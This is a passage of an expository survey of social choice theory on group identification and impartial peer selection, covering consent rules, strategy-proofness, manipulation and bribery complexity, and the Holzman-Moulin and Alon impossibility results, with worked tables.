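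When a single opinion decides whether a person belongs, Samet and Schmeidler's version of symmetry requires that opinion to be the person's own. Kasher and Rubinstein's version is too weak to require this. For example, the one-vote rule that admits everyone if member 1 claims to belong, and nobody otherwise, satisfies Kasher and Rubinstein's symmetry because it always treats everyone alike.

The case for self-declaration is weaker if a group needs only one of the two tests. In Miller's example, an economics department chooses seminar speakers, and the faculty worry that the chair could change the result by holding a separate vote for each field. Only the test for "or" matters, so the department can let any professor invite a speaker. The test for "and" would matter only if the department also combined its lists with "and". But if the group also accepts duality, either test implies the other.

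Cho and Ju point out that Miller's model makes a strong assumption. The decision about who is an officer and a gentleman may use only opinions about that combined group, not the separate opinions about officers and about gentlemen. A society that has already collected those separate opinions has little reason to ignore them.

The same tests lead to oligarchy when the classes have no names. Dimitrov and colleagues show that a rule must be an oligarchy if it passes a test for "and" and keeps any division that everyone agrees on. If a rule passes a test for "or" and treats the people being classified equally, it puts two people together whenever any judge in a fixed set does, then merges overlapping classes. A rule that passes both tests must follow one judge for everybody. With named groups, a different opinion can decide each person's case, so a rule can pass both tests without a dictator.

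### Infinite groups and degrees of membership

In a country whose borders or population may change, each citizen at each date could count as a separate member, which would make the group infinite. In *Asking infinite voters 'Who is a J?'*, Fioravanti and Tohmé claim that the liberal theorem still holds for such groups but the oligarchy theorem does not. Both claims need some correction.

The liberal theorem can be stated with Sung and Dimitrov's three conditions: symmetry, weak independence and the liberal principle. In an infinite group, however, another rule also satisfies all three. It follows people's own declarations if only finitely many people claim to belong or only finitely many do not, and otherwise it admits exactly those who do not claim to belong. Weak independence holds because changing one person's status cannot turn a finite set into an infinite one, so the status of the others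 shows which case applies. But if everyone names the even-numbered members, this rule admits the odd-numbered ones, so consensus no longer follows from the three conditions. Adding consensus as a fourth restores the theorem, because Sung and Dimitrov's later comparison of profiles does not depend on the size of the group.

The oligarchy theorem fails, but Fioravanti and Tohmé's counterexample does not show this, because it can put 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 while keeping 1 and 3 apart. A rule that does work puts two people together if all but finitely many members do. If this holds for 1 and 2 and for 2 and 3, it also holds for 1 and 3. No one has a veto, so the rule is not an oligarchy. Fioravanti and Tohmé also propose an "anti-oligarchic" rule as a new type, but it is the ordinary oligarchy of everyone outside the set that defines it.

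They leave open whether the dictatorship theorem holds for infinite groups, and expect it to fail, as Fishburn showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem does with infinitely many voters. But it does hold, because there are also infinitely many people being judged. If all members name only themselves, the rule must still admit somebody, and that person is admitted on their own vote alone. The first, second and fourth steps of Saporiti's argument, which do not need a finite group, then show that this person is a dictator.

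Opinions may also be matters of degree, as when people judge who is tall. *Fuzzy Group Identification Problems* (Fioravanti and Tohmé, 2019) studies rules that take members' ratings of everyone from 0 to 1 and give each person a final rating on the same scale. Consensus requires a person's final rating to lie between the lowest and highest ratings that members give them.

The liberal rule, which gives people the rating they give themselves, remains the only possible rule if independence and the liberal principle apply at every threshold. Suppose that member 3 rates themselves 0.7 but a rule gives them only 0.4. Now suppose that everyone keeps their rating of member 3 but rates all the other members 0. Consensus then gives the other members 0. Because member 3 still rates themselves 0.7, the liberal principle requires somebody to reach 0.7, and only member 3 can. But independence requires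 member 3 to stay below 0.7, because nobody has changed their rating of member 3.

Dictatorship is easier to avoid when people are rated by degree, from 0 to 1. The mildest way to rule out "everybody" and "nobody" is to forbid giving everyone exactly 1 or everyone exactly 0. Averaging the ratings then works, because a person's average is 1 only if every member gives them 1. Averaging also satisfies consensus, and each person's final rating depends only on the ratings members give that person.

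Averaging fails under a stricter restriction, that at least one person must reach a threshold such as 0.5 and at least one must fall short of it. If the three members who submitted {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} give 1 to the people on their lists and 0 to the person they leave out, everyone averages two thirds, so no one falls short. Fioravanti and Tohmé conclude that only dictatorship is possible under this restriction. But their proof shows only that, if independence applies at the threshold, one member decides who reaches it. The others can still influence the exact ratings. For example, a rule could give each person the highest rating they receive if member 1 rates them at least 0.5, and the lowest if not.

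## Can members gain by misreporting, and can self-opinions be ignored?

An opinion profile records what members believe, which may differ from what they want. Member 3 in the five-person table does not claim to belong, but the table does not show whether 3 wants to be in the group. To say whether anyone gains by misreporting, we need an assumption about what members want. They may want the outcome to match their honest opinions, or to be included regardless of what they believe.

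### When members want the outcome to match their opinions

Cho and Saporiti (2015), in *Incentives, Fairness, and Efficiency in Group Identification*, make the first assumption. They derive a partial ranking of outcomes from each member's list, rather than asking members to rank all the possible outcomes, of which a group of ten has 1,024. A member prefers one outcome to another if, in that member's opinion, everyone misclassified in the first is also misclassified in the second.

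For example, suppose member 1 names {1, 2}. The outcome {1, 2, 3} is wrong only about member 3, while {1, 3} is wrong about both 2 and 3, so member 1 prefers {1, 2, 3}. But {1} is wrong only about member 2, and the list does not show which of the two mistakes matters more to member 1. The preferences are therefore incomplete, because they do not rank {1} against {1, 2, 3}. They also assume separability, meaning that what a member wants for one person does not depend on who else gets in.

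A rule is strategy-proof in this setting if reporting an honest list always gives a member either the same outcome as any other list would, or a better outcome. The rule fails if a lie can lead to an outcome that cannot be ranked against the honest one, because some people with the same honest list would prefer the outcome of the lie.

Cho and Saporiti prove that a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it satisfies monotonicity and strong independence. Suppose that member 1 changes member 2's status by adding member 4 to their list. Member 1's opinion of 2 is the same in both lists, so only one list gives 2 the status that member 1 wants. If the other list is the honest one, member 1 can gain by misreporting. Now suppose that adding 4 to the list removes 4 from the group. A member who thinks that 4 belongs would then do better to leave 4 off the list. If a rule meets both conditions, a vote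 about 4 can affect only 4, and only in the direction of the vote, so honesty is best in both cases.

Kasher's method, in which members bring in others, fails this test. Suppose member 4's honest list is {3, 4} instead of {1, 3, 4}. Then nobody has everyone's support, so the method admits no one. If 4 adds member 1 to the list, the core is {1}, member 1 brings in 2, 2 brings in 3, and 3 brings in 4. Anyone in 4's position who cares most about being admitted therefore gains by lying.

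More rules would be strategy-proof if members wanted as few mistakes as possible. A club of five could choose between the slates {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5} by counting each list as a vote for the slate it resembles more. Members who count all mistakes equally cannot gain by lying. But the list {2, 3, 4} differs from {1, 2} in three places and from {3, 4, 5} in two, so it counts as a vote for {3, 4, 5}. A member with this list who cares mainly about member 2 would do better to submit {1, 2}. Cho and Saporiti show that the two kinds of strategy-proofness coincide if the rule also satisfies strong independence.

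### Equitable committees

All strategy-proof rules use *voting by committees*. For each member j, the rule specifies which coalitions are winning, and j gets in exactly when the people who name j form a winning coalition. A winning coalition must still win if more people join it. These coalitions make up j's "committee", and different members may have different committees.

Such a rule can favour some members over others, so Cho and Saporiti add *equal treatment of equals*. Two members are equals if they submit the same list and every member has the same opinion of both. Equals must have the same status. This requirement is weaker than Kasher and Rubinstein's symmetry. For example, if members 1 and 2 each name only themselves, and nobody else names either, they are symmetric but not equals, because their lists differ.

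Committees are *equitable* if, for any two members, every coalition that can admit one but not the other contains exactly one of the two. If two members are equals, their opinions of themselves and of each other are all the same. Their supporters therefore include both of them or neither, so a coalition that contains only one of them never decides whether either is admitted. Cho and Saporiti's main theorem is that a rule satisfies strategy-proofness and equal treatment of equals exactly when it is voting by equitable committees.

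All the rules in this table are strategy-proof, but they differ in how fairly they treat members:

| Rule | Who must name member j | Result in the five-person table | Equal treatment of equals | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | j | {1, 2, 4, 5} | yes | yes |
| Consent rule with s = t = 2 | j and one other, or all four others | {1, 2, 4} | yes | yes |
| Dictatorship of member 3 | member 3 | {1, 4} | yes | no |
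| Oligarchy of members 1 and 2 | members 1 and 2 | {1, 2} | yes | no |
| Circle, in which 1 decides about 2, and so on | the member before j | {1, 2, 3, 4} | no | no |

Dictatorship and oligarchy satisfy equal treatment of equals because the same coalitions win whoever is being judged. The condition is therefore a weak safeguard, since it protects people only as candidates, not as judges. Cho and Saporiti see a use for such rules when members differ in power or expertise, as in the UN Security Council. If Samet and Schmeidler's symmetry replaces equal treatment, only the consent rules remain.

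The published version, Cho and Saporiti (2020), *Group identification with (incomplete) preferences*, also covers efficiency, which requires very little. An outcome is efficient exactly when it follows every unanimous opinion, and a strategy-proof rule is efficient exactly when it does not fix anybody's status in advance. Ju's much stricter results concern people who can compare all outcomes. If two people each name only themselves, admitting both and admitting neither are not comparable in Cho and Saporiti's ranking, so each outcome counts as efficient, even if the two people would rather both get in.

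Manipulation is harder to prevent with three or more groups. In *Strategy-proof multinary group identification*, Achuthankutty (2024) shows that one-vote rules are manipulable. For example, Cho and Ju's conditions allow a rule in which member 2's opinion of member 3 decides member 1's group. If member 2 thinks that 1 is a J and 3 is a K, 2 can get 1 into J by calling 3 a J. The liberal rule is also a one-vote rule, but it does not have this weakness, because the vote that decides a person's group is about that person. Achuthankutty also shows that strategy-proof rules can be decomposed into simpler ones.

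Even deciding each person's case separately is not enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose three people put member 1 in J, three put 1 in K and one puts 1 in L, and plurality rule breaks ties in favour of J. If the person who chose L prefers K to J, they gain by voting for K.

### When everyone wants to be in

*Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* notes that group identification, unlike theories of peer selection, does not assume that everyone wants to be selected. But membership of a people or profession can bring money, votes or status. If everyone wants it and says whatever helps them get it, the liberal rule admits everybody. If membership instead brings a burden, such as liability for military service, the rule may admit nobody.

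Misreporting does less damage under other consent rules. These rules satisfy strong independence, so members can affect their own status only through what they say about themselves. If all members claim to belong, the quota t no longer matters, and each needs s − 1 votes from others. In the five-person table with s = t = 2, member 3 would claim to belong and get in, changing the result from {1, 2, 4} to {1, 2, 3, 4}.

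A group can remove the incentive to make false claims by counting only the opinions of others. It chooses a quota q between 1 and n − 1 and admits each person named by at least q others. In the table, members 1 to 5 have 4, 1, 3, 1 and 0 votes from others. A quota of one gives {1, 2, 3, 4}, a quota of two gives {1, 3}, and a quota of four gives {1}.

This rule is impartial because no part of a member's list affects that member's status. It is the consent rule with s = q + 1 and t = n + 1 − q, which gives a member's own opinion no weight, so it also satisfies symmetry, monotonicity and strong independence. It satisfies consensus because a person named by everyone has n − 1 votes from others, enough to meet any of these quotas, and a person named by nobody has none. No other impartial rule satisfies all four conditions, since it would have to be a consent rule that ignores members' opinions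 of themselves. For a group of five, four impartial rules satisfy these conditions.

Like all consent rules, they are also strategy-proof in Cho and Saporiti's sense. Members who want an accurate outcome have no reason to lie, and neither do members who only want to get in.

But these rules break the liberal principle. If all five members name only themselves, no one gets a vote from anyone else, so the rules admit nobody, although everyone claims to belong. If all five name everyone except themselves, the rules admit everybody, although no one claims to belong.

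No impartial rule can satisfy both consensus and the liberal principle. Together, these conditions require the rule to admit member 4 when 4 names only themselves and the others name nobody. If 4 then names nobody, consensus requires the rule to exclude 4, so 4's own report has changed 4's status.

A quota of two also admits member 3, who does not claim to belong. To avoid forcing membership on anyone, a group could let people decline. This would technically break impartiality, because people could keep themselves out. But it would not help anyone get in, since they would still need the same number of votes from others.

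### Decisiveness, symmetry and impartiality

As Fioravanti and Tohmé proved, the liberal rule is the only one that satisfies decisiveness and symmetry in a group of three or more. The liberal rule is not impartial, so no rule for such a group can satisfy decisiveness, symmetry and impartiality together. Any two of the three are compatible:

| Rule | Decisiveness | Symmetry | Impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|
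| Liberal | yes | yes | no |
| Circle, in which 1 decides about 2, and so on | yes | no | yes |
| Quota of votes from others | no | yes | yes |

If the rule must also satisfy strong independence, it cannot have even one decisive member. If it had one, symmetry would give all members the final say about themselves, which would violate impartiality. A rule for a group of two can have all three properties if each member decides about the other, which is the same as a quota of one vote from others.

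So impartiality is easy when any number of people can be chosen, because the group can decide each person's case separately and ignore that person's opinion of themselves. This no longer works if one person's place depends on who else gets in, because members can then help themselves through what they say about others. Under Kasher's method, member 4 got in by naming member 1, so ignoring self-opinions would not have prevented the manipulation. A single prize connects the members' cases even more closely, since only one person can win.

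### Letting experts identify experts

A quota gives all judges the same weight, which may be a mistake when a group wants to find its experts. Sziklai (2015) argues that experts are better than others at recognising experts, so the people selected should support one another's selection (*On how to identify experts in a community*). The journal version is Sziklai (2018), *How to identify experts in a community?*.

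A member's *top candidates* are those on their list with more votes from the whole group than anyone else on it, including ties. Sziklai's method starts with everybody and repeatedly removes anyone who is not a top candidate of someone still in, until nobody else drops out. In the five-person table, all members name member 1, who has the most votes, so the result is {1}.

Sziklai's model allows some people to judge without being eligible, such as previous winners of a prize. The method is the only rule that satisfies three conditions:

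- **Strong stability:** When everyone is eligible, the people selected must be exactly the top candidates of the people selected.
- **Exhaustiveness:** If the group makes the selected people ineligible and applies the rule again, it must not find anyone new.
- **Existence:** The rule must select somebody if there is a set of people who are exactly the top candidates of its own members, and at least one of them is eligible.

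The method satisfies consensus and symmetry, but it violates monotonicity and even weak independence. For example, suppose that in a group of four, member 1 names 2, member 2 names 1 and 3, and member 3 names nobody. The result depends on member 4:

| Member 4's list | Who is selected |
|---|---|
| empty | {1, 2, 3} |
| {1} | {1, 2} |
| {3} | nobody |

In the first row, members 1 and 3 have one vote each, so both are member 2's top candidates. If member 4 names 1, then 1 has more votes than 3, and 3 loses their place although nobody has changed their mind about 3. If member 4 names 3 instead, 3 becomes member 2's only top candidate. Member 1 then drops out, followed by 2 and finally 3, so 3 loses their place because of the extra vote for them.

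Sziklai points out that monotonicity does not suit some categories. For example, a band stops being underground if too many people name it as underground. But this does not justify violating monotonicity for experts, because an extra recommendation is not evidence that someone lacks expertise.

Sziklai tested the method on citations in 88 articles by 57 authors about the nucleolus, a way of dividing the gains from cooperation in game theory. It selected Michael Maschler and David Schmeidler, who also ranked highest on three standard measures of importance in a network. This is only modest support for the method, because the three measures used the same citations and the test included only recognised experts, so it did not show whether the method can tell experts from other people. In *Ranking institutions within a discipline*, Sziklai (2021) extends the method to institutions, adds a setting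 for how exclusive the list should be, and demonstrates the new version on game theory literature from 2008 to 2017.

The method assumes honest opinions, and Sziklai acknowledges that people can manipulate it. Researchers can get themselves selected by citing only their own work and that of little-known colleagues. In the five-person table, member 5 can do this by removing members 1 and 3 from their list. Member 5 is then their own top candidate, and the result is {1, 5}, although nobody else names 5. Ignoring self-citations would prevent this, but two people could still get selected by naming only each other.

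### When members give grades

If members grade one another, discarding the grades they give themselves seems an obvious way to reduce bias. But Ng and Sun (2003), in *Exclusion of self evaluations in peer ratings*, show that this can put B above A even though everyone, including B, ranks A above B. The following grades have this effect:

| Judge | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 9 |
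| **B** | 5 | 4 |
| **C** | 7 | 6 |
| **Average without self-grades** | 6 | 7.5 |

All three judges give A one point more than B. But A is a generous judge and B is a strict one, so discarding self-grades removes a high grade from A's average and a low grade from B's. Ng and Sun prove that no ranking method that excludes self-grades can satisfy monotonicity, neutrality and a weak form of unanimity. They discuss several remedies but find no ideal one.

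Asking for rankings instead of grades eliminates differences in strictness, but unanimous opinions can still conflict. Suppose that five people rank one another as follows:

| Judge | Ranking of the others, best first |
|---|---|
| **Member 1** | 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| **Member 2** | 1, 5, 4, 3 |
| **Member 3** | 2, 1, 5, 4 |
| **Member 4** | 3, 2, 1, 5 |
| **Member 5** | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

Everyone who ranks both 1 and 2 puts 2 higher. Likewise, the judges unanimously put 3 above 2, 4 above 3, 5 above 4, and 1 above 5. No ranking can respect all five opinions, because they form a cycle.

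Okumura (2023), in *Social Welfare Functions with Voters Qualifications*, proves more generally that if every two people have at least one judge in common, a method can always respect such unanimous opinions only if some judge ranks everybody. Adding one outside judge who ranks everybody makes this possible. But if the order of two people may depend only on how judges rank those two, the outside judge becomes a dictator.

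Another solution is to limit who judges whom. *Collective Evaluation Problem* (Okumura, 2024) shows that a ranking can always respect unanimity if every circle formed by the comparisons judges may make has a judge who ranks everyone in it. If nobody ranks the whole group, this condition can hold only if there are pairs of members whom no judge compares.

Yes-or-no opinions are less of a problem. Suppose that everyone who names B also names A, and at least one person names A but not B. Ignoring self-opinions costs A at most one vote, so A still has at least as many votes as B, and no quota can admit B and exclude A. If exactly the same people name both, however, a quota can admit one and exclude the other. For example, if A and C each name A and B, and B names nobody, then A has one vote from others and B has two. A quota of two admits only B, even though each person judges A and B alike.

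### When outsiders interfere

An outsider can also influence the result by changing who takes part. Yang and Dimitrov study an outsider who wants certain people selected and tries to achieve this by adding members, removing them, or splitting the group in two and holding a final round among those each part selects. None of these works under the liberal rule. Under the other consent rules, adding members cannot help if s = 1 and is NP-hard to plan if s is at least 2, which means that no known method is fast in every large case. Removing members cannot help if t = 1, is easy to plan if t = 2, and is NP-hard if t is at least 3. Splitting the group cannot help if t = 1 and is NP-hard otherwise. Under Kasher's method, additions are hard to plan but removals are easy. Under the variant that starts with self-declared members, additions are also hard to plan, while removing members or splitting the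 group cannot help. This difficulty offers limited protection, because planning additions or removals under a consent rule becomes manageable if the outsider wants to help only a few people.

An outsider might instead bribe members, either for their whole lists or for single opinions. When the aim is to get people in, Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained View on Bribery for Group Identification*, report opposite results for the two kinds of rules. Under consent rules, buying single opinions is easy to plan because each person's case is separate. Buying whole lists is generally hard to plan because one list can help several people, so the outsider must find the best combination. Boehmer and colleagues repeat an earlier claim that this is easy when t = 1, but Junker shows that it is easy only if s stays fixed as the group grows. Under Kasher's method and its variant, buying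 whole lists is easy to plan, but buying single opinions is hard because the outsider must find the cheapest chains of support that reach everyone they want to help. If the aim is to keep people out, both kinds of bribery are easy to plan under these two procedures. Boehmer and colleagues also use the cost of bribery to measure how secure a result is. Under majority rule in the five-person table, removing member 3 takes one changed opinion, while removing member 1 takes three.

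## What goes wrong when peers must choose exactly one of themselves?

A group that admits everyone with enough votes from others can be impartial and still respect every unanimous opinion. But it may admit several people or nobody, which is no help to a committee with one prize to award. Holzman and Moulin study the committee's problem. Each member nominates exactly one other member, nobody may abstain, and the rule must always name one winner. Besides impartiality, they consider five conditions:

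| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No dummy | Every member's nomination changes the winner in at least one case. |
| No exclusion | Every member wins in at least one case. |
| Positive unanimity | A member whom all the others nominate wins. |
| Negative unanimity | A member whom nobody nominates does not win. |
| Monotonicity | An extra nomination never costs the winner the prize. |

A group of seven can serve as an example:

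| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nominates** | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| **Nominations received** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Plurality rule, which gives the prize to the member with the most nominations, meets all five conditions if a fixed order breaks ties. But it is not impartial, whatever the order. Here, members 3 and 6 tie. If the order favours member 3, member 6 could have won by nominating member 2 instead of member 3.

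### Rules with a default winner

A rule can become impartial by ignoring votes that members could use to help themselves. *Plurality with default* first fixes a default member, say member 1, whose vote never counts. It then compares each other member with every rival, leaving out the votes of the two being compared. Anyone who beats every rival wins, and if nobody does, the default member wins. In the comparison between 3 and 6, the rule drops 6's vote for 3 and the default member's vote for 6. That leaves two votes each, so neither wins, and the prize goes to member 1, whom nobody nominated.

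This rule is impartial because members' votes never count in their own comparisons. But it makes member 1 a dummy, breaks negative unanimity, and can make the default member lose by gaining support. Suppose that in a group of five with member 5 as the default, members 1 and 3 nominate 2, while members 2 and 4 nominate 1. Members 1 and 2 have one vote each in their comparison, so 5 wins. If member 3 nominates 5 instead, member 2 has no votes in that comparison. Member 1 then beats everybody, so the extra vote for 5 makes 5 lose.

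*Majority with default* is simpler. Anyone other than the default member wins with a strict majority of the votes that count, or four out of six in the group of seven. This rule is monotonic, but the default member wins even more often.

Under *majority with default-maker*, member 1 can't win, but the person member 1 nominates becomes the default winner. Another member wins instead if they get at least four nominations, not counting the default winner's. In the example, member 1 nominates 6 and nobody else has four nominations, so 6 wins. Every winner now has at least one nomination.

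Member 1, whose nominee becomes the default winner, has to be ineligible, because otherwise member 1's own ballot could affect whether member 1 wins. Suppose member 1 could also win with four votes and had exactly four supporters. If member 1 nominated one of them, that supporter would become the default winner and their vote would no longer count, so member 1 would lose. Member 1 could keep all four votes and win by nominating someone else.

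| Rule | Winner in the example | Conditions it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality with default 1 | 1 | No dummy, negative unanimity, monotonicity |
| Majority with default 1 | 1 | No dummy, negative unanimity |
| Majority with default-maker 1 | 6 | No exclusion, positive unanimity |

The last rule violates both "no exclusion" and "positive unanimity", and the two failures are connected. If an impartial, monotonic rule lets member 1 win in some case, then 1 still wins after all the others switch their nominations to 1, whomever 1 nominates. So anyone who can win at all must win with everyone else's support, which means that a rule violating positive unanimity must exclude someone.

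### Dividing the group into districts

Holzman and Moulin's *partition methods* spread power more evenly. They divide a group of at least seven into two or more districts, such as the fields of a scientific academy. One district has at least four members, including a default member, and the others have at least three each. Members may nominate people from any district. The rule then works as follows:

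1. In each district, it looks for a *local winner*, a member with a majority of the district's own nominations. In a district of m members, the quota is (m + 1)/2, rounded up. In the default member's district, that member's nomination does not count, and the quota is m/2, rounded up.
2. If there is no local winner anywhere, the default member wins. If there is exactly one, that person wins.
3. If there are several, everyone who is not a local winner acts as a voter. The rule counts these voters' original nominations, and the local winner with the most wins. A fixed order of the districts breaks ties.

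Let the districts in the example be {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, each with a quota of two, and let member 1 be the default. Members 2 and 4 nominate 3 in the first district, and members 5 and 7 nominate 6 in the second, so 3 and 6 are both local winners.

Of the five voters in the last step, members 1, 5 and 7 nominate 6, while members 2 and 4 nominate 3, so 6 wins by three votes to two. Plurality rule produced a tie because it also counted 6's vote for 3.

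Member 6's vote can't help member 6 at any stage. Whether 6 is a local winner depends on 5 and 7, and 6 can't stop 3 from being a local winner because only nominations from the first district count there. In the last step 6 is a candidate, so 6's vote doesn't count. If member 1 had nominated 3 instead, 3 would have won by three to two however 6 voted.

Step 1 does not count the nomination of member 1, the default member. If it did, member 1 could sometimes prevent a majority in the district by nominating an outsider, and then win by default.

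Partition methods are monotonic, and every member influences every other, meaning that one member's vote sometimes decides whether the other wins. Even the default member, member 1, has influence, since its vote can decide between 3 and 6. But no member can move the prize between two members of another district. Member 1 can help 3 beat 6 but can never make 5 win in place of 6, because votes from outside their district don't count in choosing its local winner.

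For groups of at least 13, Holzman and Moulin also construct *cross-partition methods*, under which any member's vote can sometimes move the prize between any two others. In their example, there are three districts, each divided both by age and by sex. A candidate from the first district qualifies if everyone in one age group of the second district and everyone of one sex in the third vote for them. Further rules apply when nobody qualifies this way. Holzman and Moulin consider these methods too complex for practical use.

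Partition methods still violate negative unanimity, because the default member can win without any nominations. How much this matters depends on how people vote. If all seven members nominated at random, there would be no local winner about 77% of the time, compared with about 10% if they nominated at random within their own districts. Holzman and Moulin argue that people are likely to favour their own field when districts are natural, and that a default win should be very rare when there are many districts.

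Asking members to rank all their peers makes the district method more reliable, because everyone then has a first choice within their own district. Moulin shows that if the rankings are random and the districts stay small, the chance of a default win approaches zero as the group grows. Each additional district of three members divides that chance by four.

### Why the ballots need names

To use a partition method, the organisers must know who cast each vote, so they can check the voter's district and whether the voter is a local winner. Members may dislike this if they fear offending a colleague. But no useful impartial rule can avoid it in this setting. Holzman and Moulin prove that if the winner depends only on how many nominations each member receives, an impartial rule must give the prize to the same person however members vote.

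The proof has two steps. The first is to show that whether member 3 wins can depend only on 3's own total. Suppose that one vote moves from member 1 to member 2 while 3's total stays the same. Since only the totals matter, we may assume that the vote is member 3's own, and by impartiality it cannot affect whether 3 wins. (A few very lopsided totals need an extra step.)

Suppose that each member of a group of five has one nomination and that member 1 wins. By the first step, 1 wins whenever 1 has exactly one nomination. If someone else could win, say member 2 with three nominations, 2 would win whenever 2 has three. But if the totals were 1, 3, 1, 0 and 0, both would have to win. So member 1 always wins.

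The conflict arises because only one peer can be chosen, since a rule that admits everyone with enough votes from others works without recording who cast each ballot.

Another solution is to restrict whom members may nominate. In one of Moulin's examples, everyone nominates somebody more senior than themselves, and the most junior nominee wins. A member's own vote cannot affect whether they win, because it goes to somebody more senior, and the organisers need to know only who was nominated. However, the most junior member can never win, and the most senior has nobody to nominate. Lotteries allow further possibilities, and *Symmetry and impartial lotteries* (Mackenzie, 2015) characterises all the impartial rules that treat members alike as voters.

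### Unanimous support and unanimous rejection

Holzman and Moulin regard their second impossibility as more serious. No impartial rule for choosing a single winner satisfies both positive and negative unanimity.

If members may abstain, negative unanimity alone conflicts with impartiality. Suppose everyone abstains and the rule gives the prize to member 1. If member 1 nominates member 2 instead of abstaining, impartiality requires that member 1 still win. But member 2 now has the only nomination, so giving the prize to member 1 violates negative unanimity.

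This argument fails if everyone must nominate someone. The majority with default-maker rule then satisfies both impartiality and negative unanimity, so a contradiction requires positive unanimity as well.

Tamura (2016) shows in *Essays in Mechanism Design* that positive unanimity is enough by itself when there are three members. Suppose that 1 nominates 2, 2 nominates 3, and 3 nominates 1. If member 1 switched to 3, then 3 would have both of the others' votes and would win. Member 1 would therefore lose, and by impartiality 1 must also lose without the switch. The same reasoning applies to members 2 and 3, so nobody can win.

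The proof for larger groups uses lotteries, although the theorem is about rules without them. If a rule satisfies all three conditions, we can turn it into a lottery by renumbering the members at random, applying the rule, and then restoring the original numbers. Members in the same position then have the same chance of winning. A member's chance still does not depend on their own vote, a member without nominations still has no chance, and a member whom all the others nominate still wins for certain.

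For four members, these properties determine the chances in four profiles:

| Profile | 1 nominates | 2 nominates | 3 nominates | 4 nominates | Chances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| **B** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 |
| **C** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 |
| **D** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0 |

- **A:** The nominations form a circle, so all four members are in the same position and have equal chances.
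- **B:** Nobody nominates 2 or 4, so they have no chance. Members 1 and 3 are in the same position and have a half each.
- **C:** This differs from A only in member 3's vote, so 3 keeps a chance of 1/4. It differs from B only in member 1's vote, so 1 keeps a chance of 1/2. Member 4 has no nominations, which leaves 1/4 for member 2.
- **D:** This differs from C only in member 2's vote, so 2 keeps a chance of 1/4. Members 3 and 4 have no nominations, which leaves 3/4 for member 1.

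In D, all the others nominate member 1, so 1 should win for certain. But 1's chance is only 3/4, so no such rule exists.

For a group of n members, the same conditions give the unanimous favourite a chance of (n − 1)/n. The general proof uses profiles in which some members nominate one another in a circle and everyone else nominates somebody in the circle. Any member of the circle can make it one person longer by changing their own vote, which does not affect their own chance. This pairs each possible position in a circle with an even number of members with a position in a circle with an odd number, except that the unanimous favourite's position is left unpaired. Holzman and Moulin add up the chances over all the even circles, subtract those over all the odd ones, and are left with (n − 1)/n. The argument also shows that a lottery does not avoid the impossibility.

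An impartial rule must therefore either sometimes reward someone whom nobody nominated or sometimes pass over someone whom everyone else nominated. If all the others nominate member 1 and the rule passes over 1, it can avoid the first failure only by giving the prize to 1's nominee, the only other member with a nomination. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) notes that the winner may have no nominations, or may have one when somebody else has n − 1.

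The first failure seems easier to accept than the second, which denies the prize to the one person everyone else agrees should win. Under a partition method, a person without nominations wins only when no district agrees on anybody, and the organisers can choose a respected member as the default in advance.

Every monotonic rule that excludes nobody satisfies positive unanimity, so it must sometimes give the prize to a member whom nobody nominated. Without monotonicity, a rule for five or more members can avoid this while still letting each member win in some case. In Holzman and Moulin's five-member example, member 5 wins only if two of the others nominate the same rival and a third nominates 5, so extra support can make member 5 lose the prize.

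The difficulty comes from respecting members' opinions, since impartiality alone is easy to achieve in a group of four. Suppose each member sends a meaningless signal of 0 or 1. Moulin gives a rule under which each member wins in 4 of the 16 cases and no member's signal affects whether they win. For example, member 1 wins when the other three all send the same signal. The rule treats the four members almost equally, but it cannot identify who deserves the prize.

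### When the group chooses several winners

Alon and colleagues independently reached a similar impossibility result. In their model, members may nominate any number of others, including none, and the rule selects exactly k of the n members. They show that for every k from 1 to n − 1, every impartial rule without lotteries sometimes selects only people nobody nominated, even though someone else was nominated.

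This is surprising when k is large. If a group of five selects four people, the rule only has to avoid leaving out the one person who has any votes. Alon and colleagues compare this to a version of the television show *Survivor* in which members vote for someone they trust and one member must leave.

The proof relies on counting how often the rule selects each person. Suppose the rule does not select member 5 when nobody nominates anyone. Consider the 16 profiles in which each of the other four members either nominates only 5 or abstains. In 15 of them, an odd number, 5 is the only person with a nomination, so the rule must select 5.

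Each of the other members wins an even number of times. The 16 profiles form pairs that differ only in member 1's vote, and by impartiality member 1 wins in both profiles of a pair or in neither. The same argument applies to members 2, 3 and 4. The total number of selections is therefore odd, but the rule selects k people in each of the 16 profiles, so the total is 16k, which is even.

Neither impossibility implies the other. Alon and colleagues' theorem covers any fixed number of winners and does not assume positive unanimity, but its proof depends on abstentions. Holzman and Moulin's theorem covers only one winner, but it holds even when everyone must make exactly one nomination. *Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (2023) notes that rules for arbitrary nominations violate a weaker condition than rules for single nominations do. A committee that bans abstentions can therefore guarantee that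 the winner has at least one nomination, but it must give up positive unanimity to do so.

### What does a selfish member gain from honesty?

All these rules assume that members care only about whether they themselves are chosen. The theory also covers unwelcome tasks, since no member's ballot affects their own chance of being chosen. But an impartial rule ignores whether members want to be chosen, so it may assign a task to someone who hates it when someone else would have enjoyed it.

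In *Impartial Peer Evaluation*, Moulin defines impartiality more generally. A rule is impartial if a member's message never affects the parts of the decision that member cares about. Members then cannot use their messages strategically, because they are indifferent among all the outcomes they can bring about.

This indifference is also the main objection to impartiality. A selfish member does equally well by nominating the best candidate, the worst candidate, or a random one. Holzman and Moulin conclude that they can set incentives aside and study only how a rule combines opinions. Tamura finds it natural to assume that members will report honestly.

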